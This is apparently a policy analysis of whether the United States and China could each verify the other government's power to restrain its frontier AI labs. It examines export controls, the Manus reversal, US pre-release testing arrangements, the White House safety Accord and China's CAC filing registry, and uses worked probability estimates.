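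The proposal is therefore much milder than some ideas officials discussed in July. Foreigners would keep their online access, which Washington's order of 12 June took away from users of Anthropic's two models. Labs could still publish their weights, and the ministry promised to grant automatic licences almost as soon as companies applied. Either the companies persuaded officials to retreat, or officials never intended to go further. The second explanation fits lab leaders' statements in July that they felt no pressure to stop publishing weights. Asia Society suggested at the time that the labs might not yet know of the plans, or that officials might disagree among themselves or be considering something narrower than closing the models.

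The full list is still a draft, but companies already have to register before they export the technologies on it. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this process for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account added that AI companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Two quick approvals for companies that wanted them are poor evidence of government control. A refusal would be far more informative, particularly if the lab then withheld a model it had already promised to foreign customers.

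One of the ministry's stated reasons was to keep AI under human control, which would also be the purpose of an agreement on training. But the rules govern where technology goes, so a lab could train and use any model in China without applying for an export licence.

### Where Beijing's control looks weaker

American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips to China and other destinations. Such smuggling is weak evidence that Chinese companies are hard to control, though people often cite it. The smugglers were breaking American law, and Beijing had no obvious reason to stop them. Smuggling is a problem for a future agreement mainly because companies that have hidden chips from American officials might hide them from Chinese officials too.

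Training abroad is a more serious problem. Chinese labs still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners outside China, according to Asia Society. Chinese inspectors cannot freely enter a data centre in another country. Beijing could still order the parent company to stop, and the Manus case suggests that it can put heavy pressure on people and owners within its reach. But it would first have to learn about the training, perhaps from a foreign landlord with no duty to report it.

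Central and local governments want shares in some start-ups, but those that plan to expand overseas often resist because foreign customers distrust state ownership. Asia Society calls this tension underappreciated. DeepSeek is already partly state-owned, so Beijing may have more influence over it than over labs that turned down state investment.

Local governments have their own reasons to protect companies. Asia Society reports that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, and that they offer AI firms offices, some computing power and access to senior officials. A local leader who shut down a successful lab would do worse on several of these measures.

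A cryptocurrency case shows how far such protection can go. In 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for corruption and abuse of power. Xiao had helped a bitcoin-mining company whose machines at times used about a tenth of the city's electricity. He had told officials to hide this by falsifying statistics and changing how they classified the company's power use. Like AI data centres, bitcoin mines fill large buildings with computers and use a lot of power. The central government eventually found out, but the mining had gone on for several years, whereas a secret training run might need only a few months.

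### Can Beijing control what a lab trains?

In Beijing's best-known attempt to influence a lab's training, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Chinese-made Huawei chips, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. DeepSeek tried, had persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, though it kept using Huawei's to run the model. This suggests that DeepSeek took officials' wishes seriously. But officials had only encouraged the switch, and they wanted a successful model as much as the company did, so nobody can tell what would have happened if they had insisted.

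A month later the internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large firms to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. This was closer to control over training, because the firms had wanted the chips. Washington could partly check the result in Nvidia's sales, but American export controls were also reducing those sales. The firms could also rent better chips abroad, so the instruction changed where they got their computing power more than what they did with it.

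Asia Society found that Chinese AI developers consider existing constraints burdensome but follow them, and that regulators care mainly about politically sensitive content and information security. Officials can test for forbidden content by asking a chatbot questions. To detect a forbidden kind of training, they would have to examine a lab's computers or records, and long experience of checking chatbots' answers would help little with that.

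Stopping a leading lab would also be a bigger sacrifice for Beijing than punishing Ant or DiDi was. China could do without a larger payments company, but a halt could leave it further behind the United States in a technology it considers vital. The losses Beijing accepted in 2020–22 show that it will sometimes put political authority ahead of growth, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would put a promise to Washington ahead of its own technological progress.

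This power is more likely to last in China than in the United States, because Beijing faces no election and a court is very unlikely to strike down an order like the one on Manus. But the same freedom lets officials drop a policy without explaining why. The one-sentence Manus order gave foreigners no way to predict when Beijing would next intervene or what might persuade it to stop.

### Pressure that outsiders cannot see

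Beijing exerts much of its influence over companies through private meetings and unpublished instructions. Washington may learn of these only when somebody talks to a reporter, as happened with the travel approvals and the summer talks on model access.

A secret order from Beijing to a lab cannot work as a deliberate signal to Washington, but it can still be what Robert Jervis calls an index, which is evidence that observers trust because they believe it is hard to manipulate. If American intelligence intercepted such an order and then saw the lab abandon a valuable project, it would have excellent evidence of control. Beijing would probably not have staged the episode unless it suspected that the Americans were listening.

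Without such access, outsiders see only what companies do, and most of it has several explanations. For example, Alibaba has kept some of its models closed. Other lab leaders described this to Asia Society as a business decision, and they may well be right. Suppose a company has a 30 per cent chance of making this choice if the government quietly directs its labs and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. An observer who initially thought there was a 40 per cent chance of such direction should then raise that estimate only to 50 per cent.

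Secrecy also hides failures, because Washington would probably never hear of it if a lab ignored a private instruction and officials let the matter drop. So even a government that gave way whenever its labs objected might never be publicly defied. A private instruction also doesn't commit a government to enforcing it, since nobody outside would see the government back down.

A government that relies on quiet pressure could later show its rival a few cases in enough detail for the rival to check them. Washington would want to see the order, the company's objections and some physical sign that the company had complied, such as a fall in a data centre's power use. Beijing would have to reveal how it deals with its companies, and would choose the cases that made it look strongest.

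### How Americans have read the record

American officials often treat a Chinese company's behaviour as a sign of what Beijing wants. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and had tried to get round export controls through shell companies in South-East Asia. If that is right, the company and the state shared an aim, so DeepSeek's conduct does not show whether Beijing could have made it act differently.

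A dispute over distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of another, was ambiguous in the same way. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Americans accused the company of distilling leading American models. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to the introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Because Beijing defended Moonshot, Washington could not tell whether Beijing could have restrained the company.

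Analysts who wrote about Manus focused mostly on what the case meant for business. O'Melveny saw Beijing as determined to keep control of AI developed in China, and warned clients that moving a company abroad might not protect it. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, saw the case as a sign that Beijing would no longer tolerate firms that evaded its rules, according to China Money Network. Both readings support the view that Beijing is powerful and willing to act when it fears losing technology to the United States. Under an agreement to halt training, Beijing would have to hold back its own labs for a different reason.

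Many Americans were already convinced of Beijing's power over its AI companies before the Manus order. Someone who thought it 80 per cent likely that Beijing controlled them, and who considered the reversal five times as likely if it did, should raise that estimate to 95 per cent. If the same person had instead learned that a lab had hidden a large data centre from the central government, and considered this three times as likely if Beijing lacked control, the estimate should have fallen to 57 per cent. Further punishments would therefore change such people's estimates less than a single well-documented failure of control would.

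## Would government testing before release show control?

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it. If officials tested every leading model, they could use their power over a lab at each launch, and a rival could see them do so without waiting for a dispute like the one over Manus. By December 2026 the United States had several testing arrangements, but none legally required labs to take part.

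Testing is evidence of control only if the lab must submit its model, officials can judge the result, and a failed test stops the release. Suppose a lab has a 90 per cent chance of submitting a dangerous model, testers have an 80 per cent chance of spotting the danger, and officials then have a 50 per cent chance of stopping a release that the lab wants. Officials would stop 36 per cent of dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise that only to 45 per cent, but if officials could always stop a release after a failed test, it would double to 72 per cent.

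A rival might see no sign of government testing. If a model passes, the lab launches it as it would have without tests. If a model fails and the lab quietly fixes it, the launch comes a few weeks late, but such delays are common anyway. A rival learns something only when officials block a release or cause a delay that the lab complains about, or when somebody discloses a result.

Testing before release also comes after most of the training, and a lab whose model failed the test could still use that model to help build the next one.

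### CAISI's agreements with the labs

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what the models can do. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

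This is good evidence that Washington can judge a model's abilities, but much weaker evidence that it can act on the results, because the labs take part by choice and CAISI cannot block a release. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits of the agreements.

Beijing knows roughly how many tests took place but not how they turned out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The absence of a publicly known refusal in more than 40 evaluations could mean that every model was safe enough, that the labs fixed every problem the testers found, or that the labs ignored some of the warnings.

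### The order of 2 June

In the spring of 2026 the White House considered a stricter policy. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models before release "just like an FDA drug", as Just Security recalled. American companies cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Trump was due to sign an order on AI in May but postponed it because he feared the policy could weaken America's lead in technology, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June asked for up to 30 days of early access to the most advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90. A Chinese official could learn from this that competition with China made Washington less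 willing to supervise its labs, and the same pressure would exist under an agreement.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A model that was dangerous for some other reason, such as its skill at biology or at designing other AI systems, would not be covered on that ground. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might have to wait longer. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before the public release.

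The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but this does not ban licensing. Another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used one of those powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

A voluntary system can miss the models that matter most. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the dangers. Making the system compulsory would probably require an act of Congress. Just Security argued that courts would immediately block a permit system that had no plausible basis in existing law.

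### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a government review before the framework required by the June order existed. OpenAI had planned to release it to everyone on 26 June. Instead it offered a preview to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The launch followed the next day, 13 days after the preview. On 21 July Google said that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

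The delay is better evidence than CAISI's tests, because outsiders could see it and OpenAI said it had wanted something else. OpenAI also said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). But it described cooperation as the best way to reach a wider release, and 13 days is a small sacrifice. Suppose a government that controls releases has a 60 per cent chance of obtaining such a delay, and one without that control has a 35 per cent chance, because a lab might agree out of goodwill. A rival that had put the chance of government control at 40 per cent should then raise its estimate to 53 per cent after seeing the delay.

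Nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows whether GPT-5.6 failed a test, passed one late or waited in a queue. If officials had found a fault and OpenAI had fixed it, a short public statement saying so would have shown that the test affected the release. Without one, Beijing can't rule out that the administration only wanted American companies and agencies to have the model first.

### Is this licensing in practice?

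Many American commentators concluded that summer that the voluntary system was effectively a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, repeated its author's prediction from when Trump signed the June order that the programme would be compulsory in practice. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay as a sign that the policy extended beyond Anthropic.

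The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, makes this argument most fully. It says officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. It sees what happened to Anthropic on 12 June as an implicit threat to every lab with a new model.

The administration says it has no such system. It can point to the wording of the June order, and the White House said on social media around the time of the signing that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. It called that level of intervention "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation, according to the law firm King & Spalding. This denial was easier to believe before 12 June. Later that month, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

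Both sides could be right, since one is describing the law and the other is describing how labs behave. If a lab waits for approval because it expects to be punished otherwise, the government controls its releases even though no law requires the approval. Beijing should not give much weight to the administration's denial that it runs a licensing system, because an administration that came to office promising to deregulate AI would probably deny it either way.

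Informal control may still be less durable than a licence. It works as long as labs believe the threat, and they might stop believing it if one of them went to court and won. No judge has yet decided whether officials can hold back a release this way. A lab facing a six-month delay would have much more reason to sue than one facing a 13-day delay.

### The secret framework

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for voluntary testing. It did not disclose what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement (Fortune, 2026). Labs' acceptance of rules they helped write is weak evidence that the government could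 impose rules they opposed.

The public does not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether the partners could include foreign governments. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked whether the framework might even prevent labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If allied governments tested the same models, they could confirm some of what Washington said about its decisions, although Beijing might not trust those governments either.

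Twenty-eight organisations of the left and right asked Trump in September to publish the framework. They included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that they had a duty to disclose its standards, requirements and structure.

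Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government then declined to produce the key documents, despite its agreement with the group that month, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

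The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials told labs which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before its release. These records date from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September. Beijing can therefore infer that American officials were approving early users throughout the summer. But the index does not show whether they ever turned down a model, and a dated record of them doing so would be better evidence of control than all 28 clearance records.

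The government has some good reasons for secrecy. A lab that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and hackers could learn which abilities worried the NSA most. The government said in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Those are good reasons to hide the test questions and the pass mark. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a test took place, when it happened, or what officials decided, and hiding those facts loses Washington most of the credit it could get abroad for enforcing its rules. Chinese spies might obtain the framework anyway, which would give Beijing reason to trust it, but Washington can't rely on that.

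### The Accord and its auditors

The safety accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September relies on private auditors instead of government testers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review progress. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed the following dates, listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

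| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company announces |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
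| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the Accord | Whether the company reports a meeting |

Companies face no stated penalty for missing these dates, and in December Semafor still called the Accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short, but Gold and Talcott's *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026) said the pact raised questions about enforcement. The task force was sterner in October, when it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The administration could still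 punish a company informally, for example by withholding contracts.

The audits also fall short of a government test. Each lab chooses its own auditor, the auditor has no deadline, and none of the dated commitments requires the lab to publish the findings or delay a release because of them. Stricter arrangements are possible. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that the development and release of frontier models can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

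The deadlines may still produce some evidence, mainly if a company misses one. Hiring an auditor is cheap and all six companies volunteered, so they would probably comply even under a weak government. Suppose the chance that all six comply is 95 per cent if the government has control and 85 per cent if it doesn't. Their compliance would then raise Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington has control from 40 to 43 per cent. But suppose one company openly ignores the December deadline and nothing happens to it. If the chance of that is 2 per cent with control and 10 per cent without, Beijing's estimate would fall from 40 to 12 per cent. Washington could therefore lose much credibility through these public deadlines but gain little, unless a company defies it and it responds.

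### Proposals for binding tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most far-reaching of the prominent proposals in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside testing, and have evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The plan therefore covers training and internal use, which a test before release does not cover.

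Those are also the parts Beijing would find hardest to check. It could read the law and confirm that the evaluators existed, but a lab does not announce when it starts using a new model for its own research. The evaluators would know, but Beijing would have to rely on their word. International inspectors already visit American chemical plants, and a similar arrangement for AI labs would give Beijing a source other than the American government. Amodei's plan would at least create the people and records such inspectors would need.

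Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would give the government less power. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Blocks would therefore be rare, but each one could be excellent evidence of control, because the lab could fight the case and a judge would have to rule against it. Beijing could then compare the ruling with what the lab did next. How good the evidence was would depend on how much of the case was public, and the government would want to keep the details of a dangerous model secret.

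Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A stronger law would not necessarily be easier for foreigners to verify. If officials could block a model without going to court, they could act faster and more often, but Beijing might see only that an expected model had failed to appear. How much Beijing could confirm under any bill would depend largely on whether officials had to publish their decisions. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It argued for disclosure as a way to prevent abuse of this power, but disclosure would also let a foreign government follow what happened.

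According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress also has a 2025 bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), that covers security testing of frontier models. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of September Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

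Passing a testing law would give Beijing some evidence that the US government is willing to restrain its AI firms, particularly if the labs had opposed the law, but many of them may not. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. If Sacks is right, a testing law would resemble the chemical weapons treaty, which American manufacturers supported. Beijing would then have to wait until a lab failed a test and objected to see whether the government would restrain it.

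### A failed test and a dated notice

Suppose Congress has passed a testing law and a leading lab submits a new model. The testers find that the model can break into well-defended networks without human help, and the government blocks its release. To protect the test, officials publish only a notice with the date, the names of the lab and the model, and the decision to block the release.

Beijing can easily confirm that the model does not go on sale, but it must also consider whether the lab had wanted to sell it. A lab that had already given up on a disappointing model might let the government take credit for stopping it. If a notice that the government had stopped a release had a 30 per cent chance of appearing when Washington controls releases and a 10 per cent chance when it does not, seeing one would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington has control from 40 to 67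 per cent.

The date of the notice helps Beijing to judge whether the lab resisted. If the lab had already announced a launch and signed up customers, staging the event would have lost it money and damaged its reputation. If Beijing put the chance of seeing this without government control at 4 per cent, its estimate that the government has control would rise to 83 per cent. If the notice came a week after the lab had postponed the launch for its own reasons, the chance without control might be 20 per cent, and the estimate would reach only 50 per cent. A government that wants Beijing to credit it with the delay should therefore publish the notice before the lab can give its own explanation.

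The case becomes ambiguous again if the lab releases the model two months later, because it may have either fixed the fault or lobbied until officials gave way. A second notice recording a successful retest would make a fix more likely, though Beijing would still have to trust American testers.

Officials could strengthen both notices by publishing a cryptographic hash of each test report. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the report's text, and it would change if anyone altered that text. Publishing it would not reveal the test, because nobody could reconstruct the report from the hash. If the two governments later agreed to exchange records, Beijing could check that Washington had not rewritten the report since publishing the hash.

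If a government promised to publish every block, Beijing could also learn from the absence of notices. Suppose 40 models go through compulsory tests, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a block if the government has control and a 1 per cent chance if it does not. The chance of seeing no notices would then be 13 per cent with control and 67 per cent without, so 40 tests with no notices would lower Beijing's estimate of the probability that the government has control from 40 to 11 per cent. Without the promise, Beijing could infer little from the absence of notices, because officials might have blocked several models in private. A government that doubted it could stop a lab would have good reason not to make the promise.

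## What does a published record of approvals show?

China already publishes a list of the AI services that companies may launch. A generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete filing, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, assesses and registers it, before it is listed. By 31 October 2026 the list held 1,245 services, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC's local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on models already listed.

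The list grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. It had 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 133 in September and October 2026. It did not disclose in its announcement how many companies had applied, how many it had turned away or why.

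### How a service gets onto the list

The CAC began with a register of algorithms. Since March 2022, companies have had to register software that recommends videos or ranks search results if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Under the rules, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), a company files within 10 working days of launching the service and includes its own assessment. Officials then have 30 working days to grant the filing, issue a number and publish it if the documents are complete, or to refuse and explain why. A refusal therefore means that paperwork is missing, and the service may already be running. The fine for failing to file is at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a tiny sum for a large technology company.

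The government's Interim Measures, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect in August 2023 and require a security assessment for generative AI in addition to the algorithm filing. Officials can ask a company to explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation. The independent researcher Collin Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, describes the assessment as a condition of operating publicly. Baidu had shown its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023, but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, 16 days after the measures took effect.

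A company files its algorithm with the national regulator and its generative AI service with the provincial one, which lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners call a "dual filing" (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). The CAC's list includes only services that have completed the process nationally. In February 2026, Beijing city officials said they had cut the average filing time there to two months and now offered applicants one-on-one guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). By late October the city accounted for 325 services, about a quarter of the national total (Qianlong, *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026).

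The security assessment follows a national technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Its predecessor, a technical document from February 2024, set out the tests in detail. The company, or an outside firm it hires, asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, all about the content of answers, from calls for subversion to leaked trade secrets. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

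### What filing covers

The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A lab can therefore train a model and use it to help design the next one without filing anything, even though an agreement on training would restrict exactly this work.

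The measures do not mention open-weight releases. A company that builds a public chatbot in China on downloaded weights has to file because it is offering a service, but it is unclear whether a lab that only publishes the weights is offering one. Hogue-Spears says the rules "regulate the service, not the model", and expects open weights to be Beijing's hardest decision because nobody can recall weights after release.

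Within this scope, the government has considerable influence over labs. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Wang (2026) explains in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that in practice they must keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and filter their models' answers. Foreigners can check this by asking a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, and Wang cites tests in which leading models refused, evaded the question or repeated the official line. This is better evidence of control than the published list, since Beijing does not choose the questions. But filtering answers costs a lab much less than abandoning a training run would.

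The government plans to extend its rules. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the agency would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The agency had already promised in July to speed up the law, according to the technology site IT Home. Caixin noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI, and Tech Jacks Solutions wrote in May that no draft was public. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, contains only a general clause on monitoring AI risks and overseeing safety, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

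According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), the new rules would cover AI from development to deployment, and developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes", which are supervised trials with more room for error. The rules could cover training for the first time, but only if the law drops the exemption for research and internal use. The officials did not say whether developers would have to disclose this information to the public or only to regulators.

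Beijing may not need to wait for the law, because Hogue-Spears argues that officials could add questions to the existing assessment about a model's hacking skills and its ability to act alone with only new technical standards. A non-binding government framework from September 2025 already names loss of control over AI as a risk. If the CAC then refused a model because it was too dangerous, it would be acting on a risk that also worries Washington, but outsiders would not see the refusal on the current list.

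### Why approvals are not enough

Suppose that the CAC has approved 700 services. If 710 companies applied, it refused 10 of them, or 1.4 per cent. If 2,000 applied, it refused 1,300, or 65 per cent. The published list would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how often the regulator refuses applicants.

Publishing the totals would help, but a refusal rate is also ambiguous. Ten refusals could mean that officials barely looked, or that the labs knew the rules and fixed their models before applying. The one-on-one guidance in Beijing probably prevents some refusals this way. And 1,300 refusals might all have gone to small start-ups that left out a form, which would be no evidence of the government's power over a frontier lab.

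A rival therefore needs to know which companies the regulator refused, and why. In a hypothetical case, Washington sees a 40 per cent chance that Beijing can keep a leading lab's product off the Chinese market. A list of 700 approvals barely changes that estimate, because a weak regulator could have published it too. Then the CAC announces that it has refused a leading lab, and the product stays off the market. If the chance of this is 25 per cent when Beijing has that power and 4 per cent when it does not, Washington's estimate rises to 81 per cent.

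The reason for the refusal determines how much Washington can infer about training. If the model had given forbidden answers about politics, a government that could not stop a training run might still have had an 18 per cent chance of refusing to approve the model. After such a refusal, an estimate of 40 per cent that Beijing could stop training would rise only to 48 per cent. Washington could infer more from a refusal on the grounds that the model could break into computer networks, especially if the lab disputed it. When officials give no reason, as in the order to undo the Manus sale, foreigners have to guess why they acted.

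The list also omits companies that never applied, but outsiders can look for those. The CAC requires apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so an American official could choose 200 Chinese AI apps at random and look up their numbers. If 190 were valid, that would be better evidence of compliance than the list alone, because the official chose the sample. However, this rule is easier to enforce than one on training runs, which are not public as apps are.

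### Refusals, delays and punishments

Some refusals are known because people at the companies disclosed them. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed its first government review. The reason was unclear, so the company asked other firms what to change. It passed on the second attempt, after several months. The list would not distinguish it from a company that had passed the first time.

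Apple waited much longer, about 21 months. It introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the United States in October 2024, but Chinese regulators approved it only in July 2026. Apple will reportedly work with Baidu and Alibaba to offer it (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). The delay is fairly good evidence that Beijing controls launches, because Apple is powerful, had a strong commercial reason to launch, and visibly sold iPhones in China without the features. But Apple may have spent some of that time finding Chinese partners. Officials may also have withheld approval to gain leverage in the trade dispute with Washington, which would still show that they have power over Apple, but not that they regularly enforce safety rules.

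Companies that skip the procedure usually receive mild punishments. In 2024 the CAC's Chongqing branch summoned a small studio for offering ChatGPT without a safety assessment, and Tech Edition published the studio's name. In March 2026 regulators in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, summoned a company that had neither registered its application nor tested its safety, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026).

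The CAC published ten enforcement cases in September 2026, which the news agency Xinhua reproduced. A company in Jiangsu had run two websites that gave users access to several large models without a security assessment. Regulators warned it and told it to correct the problem. They made a company in Sichuan take down a small program inside WeChat because it lacked both an assessment and labels on AI-generated content. The CAC withheld both companies' names, so a foreign reader cannot tell whether the Jiangsu case is the one from Wuxi or a second offence of the same kind.

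The regulator does sometimes name large companies' products. In April 2026 it penalised three ByteDance apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for failing to label AI-generated content, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). ByteDance could correct this easily. None of these cases involved a frontier lab that launched a model without filing. The leading labs may always file because they expect to lose a fight with the regulator, or officials may deal with their lapses in private.

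Enforcement on a larger scale is also hard to interpret. In July 2026 the CAC said that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the 2,200 services and applications on its lists at the end of October. The campaign suggests that officials can find many offenders, but also that thousands of products that broke the rules reached the public. Many of these products were probably minor, and failing to file was only one possible violation.

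### Regulators that publish refusals

The CAC publishes failures in another field, the security assessments that companies must pass before sending certain data out of China. It had completed 298 of these by March 2025. Of the 44 that involved "important data", seven failed, or 15.9 per cent, according to MLex's *China completes 298 data-export security assessments by March, regulator says* (2025). The 44 applications covered 509 items of data, of which the CAC approved 325, or 64 per cent. The figures do not show whether the other 184 items were all in the seven failed applications or whether some were in applications that passed. The list of AI services has no comparable figures.

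These totals still do not identify the applicants or give reasons for the decisions. The CAC included them in a guide for companies, which SESEC's *Part 2—Q&A on China’s Data Export Security Management Policies* translates. Nuclear regulators disclose more. In January 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected an application from the company Oklo to build a small reactor in Idaho. It published the decision and explained that Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the reactor's safety systems. Anyone could compare those reasons with Oklo's application, much of which was already public, and see that Oklo did not build the reactor.

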